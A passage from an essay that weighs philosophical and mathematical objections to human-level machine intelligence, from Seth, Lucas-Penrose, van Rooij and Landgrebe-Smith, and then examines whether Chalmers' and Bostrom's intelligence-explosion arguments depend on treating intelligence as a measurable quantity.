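Seth also connects minds with life, but his argument is about consciousness. He thinks probably only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and calls this view biological naturalism. Life in his sense doesn't have to be based on carbon. He suspects that we expect smarter machines to become conscious because we are both intelligent and conscious, and think of ourselves as special. When a machine talks fluently, we assume it has experiences too.

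He rejects a well-known argument for conscious computers. In this argument, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did, so the person goes on behaving as before. It would be strange if consciousness disappeared at some particular neuron, or faded away while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. The argument concludes that the finished silicon brain should be conscious.

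Seth doubts that such replacements are possible. Neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some of the electrical pulses that neurons send seem to protect the cell from harmful by-products of its metabolism, so a neuron's signals may be inseparable from the processes that keep it alive. Brains evolved without any need for the separation between software and hardware that engineers build into computers.

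An electronic circuit's function can be just as hard to separate from its hardware. Adrian Thompson used a method modeled on evolution to configure computer chips to perform various functions. Some of the resulting circuits depended on their components' position relative to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Such a circuit is hard to copy onto another chip, but an engineer could design a different one to do the same job. Likewise, Seth's examples suggest that copying a brain in silicon would be very difficult, but they leave open whether a machine with a different design could match its performance.

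Seth says his arguments make it less plausible that the right computations produce consciousness, but don't disprove it. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course and more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. According to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth calls consciousness "more likely a property of life than of computation" in a later essay.

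In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner agrees that a balanced science of AI consciousness needs Seth's view, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If nonliving machines could also have these properties, they would be no reason to limit consciousness to living things. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* says Seth's is probably the most developed case for a biological approach, although its author had previously thought the view poorly motivated.

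A participant in the LessWrong discussion traces Seth's doubts to the free energy principle, roughly the idea that living things survive by keeping their predictions about the world accurate. The participant thinks this principle, if correct, should make conscious language models seem more likely. These models learn by predicting text, but they don't have to predict well to stay alive, and that difference could be decisive for Seth.

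Seth mentions that consciousness might be useful, or even necessary, for some kinds of intelligence. If so, unconscious machines would keep failing at certain tasks, and testers could notice the failures without first agreeing on what consciousness is.

### Which objections would limit what machines can do?

| Objection | What it calls into question | Would it limit performance if sound? |
|---|---|---|
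| Searle's Chinese room | Understanding | No, since he assumes the answers are perfect |
| Putnam's rock | Whether there is a fact about which program a thing runs | No, since a machine's abilities don't depend on how we describe it |
| Van Gelder's governor | Whether human thinking is computation | Only if digital approximations are too slow or too inaccurate |
| Jaeger's argument from life | Goals, common sense and judging what is relevant | Yes |
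| Seth's biological naturalism | Consciousness | Only if some tasks require it |

Penrose's argument that mathematical insight goes beyond any algorithm would also limit performance if it were sound.

Objections that don't bear on a machine's performance may still matter a great deal for other reasons. Whether Seth is right about consciousness, for example, has no effect on how well a machine could design chips. But if he is wrong, people could create machines that suffer, and if he is right, they may give rights and sympathy to machines that feel nothing.

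Jaeger's objection is the most relevant to forecasts if he means it as a prediction about what machines can do. There would then be evidence against it if a machine in unfamiliar situations worked out what the problem was and solved it as well as people do. If he dismissed that too as mimicry, his objection would, like Searle's, place no limit on what machines can do.

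## Do mathematical theorems rule out human-level intelligence in a computer?

Jaeger draws on biology to argue that there is something no computer can do, and other critics of AI draw on mathematics. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose appeal to a theorem about proofs, and Iris van Rooij and her colleagues to one about learning. Another theorem seems to rule out any program that could tell which of all possible programs are intelligent. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that minds are too complex for mathematics to model. The disagreement is about whether the established theorems behind these arguments apply to machines that people might actually build, since hardly anyone disputes the theorems themselves.

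### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving statements from them, so a computer can check any proof in it. A computer can list all the system's theorems by checking every possible sequence of symbols to see whether it is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers.

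Gödel found a way to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers, much as a computer stores text as numbers. This let him construct, for any such system $F$, an arithmetical sentence $G$ that is true exactly when $F$ contains no proof of $G$. If $F$ did contain a proof of $G$, it would also prove that such a proof exists, because checking a proof is only arithmetic. But that amounts to proving the negation of $G$, so $F$ would be inconsistent. A consistent $F$ therefore contains no proof of $G$, which means $G$ is true.

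Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that no machine can explain a mind:

1. Suppose a machine matches a person's mathematical ability. The statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system $F$.
2. If $F$ is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot prove $G$.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, so the machine doesn't match the person after all.

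A programmer could add $G$ to the machine's axioms, but the larger system would have its own Gödel sentence, and so would a system that added such sentences automatically. Lucas concluded that, for any given machine, a mind can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

Turing had already considered this kind of objection in 1950. He replied that someone who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once, since another machine may be able to prove $G$. He also pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley later gave an example of such a limit: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it.

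### Do people know that they are consistent?

Step 3 is weak because Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true. $F$ can prove this conditional too, so a computer running $F$ can establish as much as the person. To conclude that $G$ itself is true, the person has to know that $F$ is consistent, and Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

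People have good reasons to believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a machine with stronger axioms can prove that as well. The argument works only if someone knows that the system capturing everything they could ever prove is consistent, and nobody has seen such a system. If it were a program of a billion lines, reading it at one line per second would take 32 years, and the reader would then have to rule out a contradiction anywhere among its infinitely many theorems. Experts have been wrong about far smaller systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege to point out a contradiction in the system Frege had spent years building as a foundation for arithmetic.

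Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people reject contradictions once they notice them. But a program can also notice a contradiction and revise its assumptions. Such a program is not a consistent formal system printing theorems, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what it gets right. It could assert $G$ without a proof in $F$, as a mathematician does.

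The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* also covers an objection by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. He argued that the theorem leaves open the possibility that a person is a machine but can't find out which one.

Penrose tried to avoid inspecting $F$. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his later version. Suppose $F$ captures my reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only true things, so $F$ is sound too. So is $F'$, which is $F$ plus the assumption that I am $F$. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of $F'$ is true. But $F'$ cannot prove that sentence, even though I reached it using only $F$ and that assumption. The contradiction is supposed to show that I am not $F$.

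This version depends on the claim "I know that I am sound". In a 1995 review, Chalmers argued that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer. His argument is roughly as follows. The sentence "Penrose will never accept this sentence" would be false if Penrose accepted it. If he knows that he never accepts false sentences, he can conclude that he will never accept this one. But then the sentence is true, so he should accept it. The contradiction Penrose found may therefore come from his claim to know that he is sound, in which case we can't conclude anything about $F$ from it.

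If Penrose were right, human brains would do something that no Turing machine can. He accepts this and expects a future theory of quantum physics to explain it. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that known physics contains no such process, because a Turing machine can compute anything that a known physical system can, though sometimes much more slowly. Gödel didn't think his theorem alone refuted the view that minds are machines. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve.

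### Can a machine learn to act like a person?

Van Rooij and her colleagues grant that thinking is computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they argue that finding one by training would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. She can observe as many examples as she likes of what people do in various situations. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit, such that

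$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

$s$ is a situation described in $n$ bits, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}_n$. $B$ is the set of possible behaviors, and $B_s$ contains the ones a person might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviors and 10 of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than $1/n^k$ for some fixed $k$. For example, the margin could be one in a million when $n$ is 1,000. She needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

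Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is NP-hard, which means that it is intractable unless a very widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. For example, if a method takes $2^n$ steps and a computer does a billion steps per second, an input of 50 bits takes 13 days and one of 70 bits takes 37,000 years.

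The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. They are promised that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they must work out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always solved AI-by-Learning. She could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat this several times. If her best program got 600 out of 1,000 right, she would conclude that a perfect program exists. If all of them stayed close to 500, she would conclude that none does. She would then have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, but no fast way exists, so her learning method cannot exist either.

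Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them rigorously. They say improving the systems won't help, because the errors grow out of control as situations become more complex. Building separate models of language, vision and reasoning won't help either, because combining them would mean solving the same intractable problem.

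### Human behavior is not arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ changes between the problem statement and the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, $\mathcal{D}$ describes human behavior. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate. The proof therefore shows that no method can quickly learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behavior in particular is hard to learn.

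Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that no computer can learn to recognize the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labeled images, though neural networks have done so since 2012. The reasoning would even apply to learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium gray. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program could generate. But these include data scrambled by a cryptographic hash, a procedure designed so that nobody can work out the input from the output. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behavior contains anything like that.

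Someone could reply that people can carry out any procedure with pencil and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run every procedure in their heads. If they write down the steps and the data include them, learning the procedure becomes easier. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody without the key can predict the encrypted message, so a computer's failure to do so is not interesting.

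A proof would also have to account for the learner's inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suits natural images, and the no-free-lunch theorems allow such designs. Perhaps nobody will ever find suitable biases for human behavior, but no one has proved that.

In an earlier paper from van Rooij's own group, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues noted that the problem of choosing a rational action has intractable cases too. People still choose sensible actions much of the time, so either most real situations are easier than the worst ones or people settle for good enough choices. The same could be true of learning from human data.

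Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like behavior. Van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys in a 2026 article publicized by Radboud University, citing the 2024 proof as support. Nobody seems to have published a repaired version of the proof. To answer Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical description of human behavior and a proof that it is one of the hard cases.

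Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that imitate people. A chess program can beat people without predicting their moves. It can learn from the results of its own games, which depend on the rules of chess and not on how people play.

### Why undecidable doesn't mean impossible

Some writers cite Rice's theorem of 1953 to argue that nobody can determine whether a machine is intelligent. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's answers. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether the program has it.

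Suppose a tester could tell, for any program, whether it doubles every number it is given. For any program P and input x, we could write a new program Q that first runs P on x and then doubles whatever number the user typed. Q doubles every number exactly when P stops on x. By testing Q, we would learn whether P stops on x, but Turing proved that no general procedure can determine that, so the tester cannot exist.

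Doubling every number is still a well-defined property, because every program either does it or doesn't. It is also easy to write a program that doubles every number and to prove that it does. But no test for this property can work on every program, including those written to defeat it. The Legg-Hutter score is similarly well defined but incomputable.

Rice's theorem may not apply to intelligence. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied it in 2021, but Fox argues that this was a mistake, because intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT gave the same answers but took a year over each one, people would think less of its intelligence. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on how a program works as well as on what it answers. In the argument about Q, suppose Q contains a brilliant program but has to run P first. If P takes a trillion years to stop, Q is not intelligent in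 any useful sense, so whether Q is intelligent doesn't depend only on whether P stops.

Even if Rice's theorem doesn't apply, other theorems may rule out a general test. Fox considers the question open until someone defines intelligence formally. In practice, a time limit removes the difficulty. An examiner can find out whether a program answers 100 given questions correctly within an hour each by running it for at most 100 hours. The lack of a general test matters more to people who want a guarantee that an unfamiliar machine will always behave safely.

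### Are minds too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith argued in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible, and they restate the case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They point out that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human minds are complex systems, which constantly evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and depend on context. Landgrebe and Smith think mathematics can model such systems only partially, and conclude that no computer can reproduce what minds do.

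Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a coin toss each round multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average across many players grows by 5 percent per round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent per round. If everyone starts with \$100, the average after 100 rounds is about \$13,000 because of a few very lucky players, while the typical player has 52 cents.

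Machine learning assumes that the data a system meets in use follow the same pattern as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic, so the pattern keeps changing and good results in training guarantee nothing about the future. They reject two common replies:

- Neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. But this theorem gives no assurance that training will find the right network, and it assumes a fixed function.
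- A computer could simulate the brain, since brains obey physical laws. But someone would first need the equations and starting state for roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, along with their surroundings, and nobody could measure them.

They are materialists and don't claim that the mind is anything beyond physics. Their point is that nobody can obtain the necessary models.

They are probably right that nobody will ever write down a complete model of a human brain, but an intelligent machine may not need one. They write that the brain can respond to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If so, responding well to an unpredictable world doesn't require a mathematical model that captures it. They would answer that brains can do this and algorithms cannot, but that assumes the claim they set out to prove.

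The gamble also shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to handle. A computer can work out that a player should stake only a quarter of their wealth each round. A win then multiplies their wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so a typical player turns \$100 into about \$186 after 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which is fair. But then the difficulty comes from complexity, and they offer no theorem about how much complexity is too much. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove failure, since people often cope well enough without guarantees about the future.

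### The record on FrontierMath

Mathematics is a good place to test Penrose's claim. Epoch AI compiled FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best AI score on the 50 original Tier 4 problems was about 5 percent when they launched in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best systems from each other.

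The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58 percent on that tier.

Gödel's theorem allows a computer to answer any finite list of questions correctly, so a program's success on particular research problems in mathematics cannot contradict it. Such success does count against the idea that ordinary mathematical research depends on an insight that programs lack. If research did depend on such an insight, we would expect programs to get stuck on these problems.

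Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmarks because the answers may have leaked into the training data. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, which found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it examined and signs that models had memorized some solutions. Unsolved problems are better evidence because they have no solutions to memorize. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, which had been open for 60 years. The model supplied the main breakthrough, and leading mathematicians checked it.

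This is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of symbols missing from their training data. However, mathematics has exact rules, and their main claim is about open-ended situations such as long conversations, where the relevant facts keep changing. They propose testing machines on data that developers have never seen and that examiners keep replacing, and they are confident that machines will fail. They also concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

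The mathematical results show little about whether machines are human-like, so they don't refute van Rooij and colleagues. A model could solve every Tier 4 problem and still make mistakes that no person would make. The proof also concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success on problems of any particular size can't strictly contradict it. However, a forecast that machines will outperform people doesn't require them to be human-like.

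Theorems like these rule out certain guarantees. No consistent formal system proves every truth of arithmetic, and, if the usual conjectures hold, no learning method quickly masters every pattern that a fast program can generate. Van Rooij and colleagues are right to object when people call human-level AI inevitable, since nobody has a method that is certain to produce it. But to show that it is impossible, someone would have to prove that no program can do some task that people can do. Lucas and Penrose come closest. Their task is recognizing that one's own Gödel sentence is true, but nobody has shown that people can do that.

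## Does an intelligence explosion need intelligence to be one quantity?

None of these theorems rules out a machine becoming better than people at designing machines, which is where Good expected an intelligence explosion to begin. In 2010 Chalmers broke Good's argument into premises. This makes it easier to see which parts treat intelligence as a quantity, and whether the argument needs that assumption.

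### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is a superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
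3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop.

The second premise relies on the fact that engineers can usually improve a method that works. Almost every program and most learning algorithms could be better. Human reproduction is an exception, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

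The third premise contains Good's idea. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by an amount δ. If it can create a system that exceeds it by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, the chain will eventually reach AI++. This argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a system gains intelligence, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises in the same proportion.

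The argument depends heavily on the word "proportionate". If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting system. But if the gain halves every time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the starting point. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that the success of his case may depend largely on this thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

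### Which steps need a number?

| Step | What it compares | Scale needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ is more intelligent than any person | Order | Ordinal |
| AI++ is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice | Gaps | Interval |
| Each system exceeds its creator by at least δ | Gaps | Interval |
| A 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to another 10 percent gain | Ratios | Ratio |
| AI++ has 100 times human intelligence | Ratios | Ratio |
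| Bostrom's rate of change in intelligence | Gaps over time | Interval |
| Twice the intelligence supplies twice the effort | Ratios | Ratio |

Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. If each machine is twice as intelligent as the last, the proportionality thesis holds. But on a logarithmic scale the same machines might score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains then shrink from 100 percent to 50 percent and then 33 percent, which looks like diminishing returns.

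His remedy is to use only measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence well enough. But by intuition we can mostly just rank intelligence and roughly judge a few of the differences. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than a typical physicist, but few could say whether the difference was 10 percent or 50 percent.

Part of the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only a ranking of machines by intelligence. If each machine can design a better one, the sequence keeps improving whatever scale is used, and the scale doesn't affect whether it ever overtakes a particular machine, such as one that beats every human research team. But the sequence could keep improving without ever overtaking that machine, and a ranking alone gives no way to judge from the first few steps whether it will.

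*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that predictions may vary a lot with the chosen measure of machine intelligence. To avoid relying on a threshold, it defines a strong singularity as intelligence approaching infinity in finite time, which means passing every finite threshold. The definition still works on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm also goes to infinity, but it fails on a scale with a maximum. The Legg-Hutter score can never exceed 1, so on that scale there could be no strong singularity, however good the machines became.

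### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's equation sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or $dI/dt = O/R$. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of these three quantities. He still finds the equation useful for working out what different assumptions imply.

Suppose a system puts effort into its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence, while a human team adds a fixed amount. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises with intelligence, the result can be very different. Take

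$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I + 1}{0.5\,I + 1}$$

The rate is 1.33 when $I$ is 1, 1.83 when $I$ is 10, and 1.98 when $I$ is 100. It never reaches 2, so growth becomes nearly linear and there is no explosion.

Bostrom makes the opposite assumption in his most dramatic example. He supposes that a roughly constant human effort has been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months, in line with past progress in hardware and software. This requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises, so that $R = 1/I$. When the system's own effort is added, growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

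Thorstad rejects both of Bostrom's historical assumptions, arguing that hardware capacity isn't intelligence and that research effort was far from constant. The effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

Whether a task is getting easier, in Bostrom's sense, also depends partly on the scale we use to measure the results. Even if constant effort did double intelligence every 18 months, intelligence measured on a logarithmic scale would rise by the same amount each time. Recalcitrance would then be constant instead of falling, even though the machines would be the same.

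Changing the scale can't remove the feedback, though, as long as we change the rest of the equation to match. The explosion depends on the assumption that a system with twice the intelligence supplies twice the research effort. Effort has a natural unit, such as a year of a researcher's work. We could choose a scale of intelligence that makes the assumption true by definition, but that scale would measure research labor.

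### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

The best computer chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, Thorstad notes, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He thinks anyone who claims they did should specify a notion of intelligence on which the claim is true. They should also explain why more intelligence of that kind would bring a proportionate ability to design intelligent systems, or the enormous powers people expect of a superintelligence.

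The claim that machine intelligence has multiplied since 1972 could well be true if intelligence means arithmetic operations per second, but a machine that is a million times faster isn't a million times better at designing its successor. If intelligence instead means the ability to design successors, the computers of 1972 had none, so its growth since then can't be expressed as a multiple.

Thorstad thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

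But this evidence also depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings in chess, for example, are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above can expect to score a hundred times as much. If a program gains 400 points with every generation, its rating grows linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to the original program's grows exponentially. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that growth that looks exponential on one measure may look ordinary on another, in a list of objections that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes. Walsh used the point against believers in an explosion, but it applies equally to skeptics who claim that progress has been linear.

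Thorstad has further doubts that don't depend on the scale. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, who differed only a little from an average person in design ability but designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that the example substitutes design ability for intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. If Chalmers spoke only of design ability, the example would still fail, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

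The example also comes from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Fast growth at one moment is weak evidence that it will last. A 1960 model fitted past growth in the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

### A betterness explosion

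The economist Robin Hanson parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. In his parody, someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and then to improve the theory itself. After several rounds, this person is good enough at everything to take over the world. Hanson thinks there is little reason to expect such a theory, because "better" mostly describes what people want and may not correspond to any one thing a scientist could discover. He suspects that "intelligence" is a similar label for being good at many mental tasks.

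Chalmers describes another parody, suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answers that nobody knows how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better. The limits of the human brain may also bring diminishing returns. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can argue that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects, but they have to show this, because it doesn't follow from the fact that designing machines is an intellectual activity.

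Walsh makes much the same complaint. He says the argument confuses intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy quotes this objection and replies that Chalmers proves the conclusion by mathematical induction. But the proof assumes the proportionality thesis, which Walsh is in effect denying.

François Chollet argued against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, two years before he proposed his measure of intelligence. He says that intelligence is always specialized and depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He thinks a better brain by itself would add little, because most of what people can do comes from books, tools and institutions. He also says that no individual has designed anything more intelligent than themselves, and that if people do build such a machine, it will be the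 work of a civilization over many generations. He adds that science already improves itself, and that its progress has been roughly linear although the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

Chollet's argument is strong against a lone program that rewrites itself, but weaker against an AI company, which already has the books, computers and thousands of colleagues. If people's abilities come mostly from the system around them, a feedback loop could run through that system as AI does more and more of the work in it. His claim that scientific progress is linear also requires a scale for that progress, which is no easier to choose than a scale for intelligence.

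Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that what matters about AI is its power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than its intelligence. People have gained enormous power through technology without any great change in their brains, and they could use AI to gain more. The distinction is useful because a machine that is excellent at research still needs money, equipment and permission to do anything with the results. But power isn't a single quantity either. A bank and an army are powerful in different ways, and we have no common unit for deciding which has more power. A forecaster who replaced $I$ with power in Bostrom's equation would have to answer the same questions about units.

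### Replacing intelligence with one skill

Chalmers anticipated the objection that there is no single quantity of intelligence and gave a second version of his argument that doesn't assume one. It requires a capacity, $G$, such that systems with more $G$ can create systems with proportionately more $G$. People must be able to create a system with more $G$ than they have. There must also be a second capacity, $H$, that we care about and that rises when $G$ rises far enough. If these conditions hold and nothing prevents it, $G$ will explode and $H$ will rise too. In his example, $G$ is programming ability and $H$ is some kind of reasoning.

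This answers the skeptics who deny that intelligence is one thing, because it doesn't require comparing programming with poetry. But the formal version still requires a ratio scale, because a system with twice as much $G$ as another must be able to create systems with at least twice as much $G$. Without a chosen unit, "twice the programming ability" is nearly as vague as "twice the intelligence."

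Single skills have an advantage here because many of them can be measured in units. We can measure how long two programmers take to write the same program, or how many working programs they produce in a month. With such measures, the proportionality thesis can be tested.

Speed is the simplest example. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky, who supposed that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the designers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. The argument doesn't require faster machines to be more intelligent. The laws of physics would stop the series long before the end, but the result could still be dramatic: Chalmers imagines a machine that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses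 over five years.

Benthall also replaces general intelligence with a particular skill, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He points out that an explosion requires only those abilities that help a system improve itself. One of them is prediction, which also plays a part in hacking and in manipulating people. He models a predictor that starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule, and he lists four ways it could improve:

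- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better probabilities. But it has no intelligent way to choose them without data, and data already enter through the updating.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions much by changing its own code and would mainly need better hardware and data. If these become harder to get, recalcitrance rises and growth slows.

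A limit can exist and still be far away, though. A program could become a million times faster before it reached the limit of its hardware, and real computers are so far from perfect calculation that they may have plenty of room to improve. AI companies also buy hardware and collect data all the time, so the system doesn't have to get them alone. Benthall's analysis does show that if a rapid explosion needs new chips and experiments, it can go no faster than people or machines can supply them.

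### A loop in research output

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a family of models that avoid measuring intelligence by measuring efficiency. Suppose an AI system can already do research as well as a human researcher. Let $C$ be the available computing power and $A$ the number of these AI researchers that one unit of computing power can run. The total number of AI researchers is then $L = CA$, which is a simple count. Their job is to find more efficient programs, which raises $A$. It rises at the rate

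$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The number $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The number $\beta$ allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.5, and computing power stays fixed. When $A$ doubles, there are twice as many researchers, who together work 1.74 times as fast ($2^{0.8}$). The next doubling is only 1.41 times as hard ($2^{0.5}$), so it comes sooner. If we swap the two values, difficulty grows more than research speed, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

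| Doubling of $A$ | $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$ | $\lambda = \beta$ | $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| Total for ten | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

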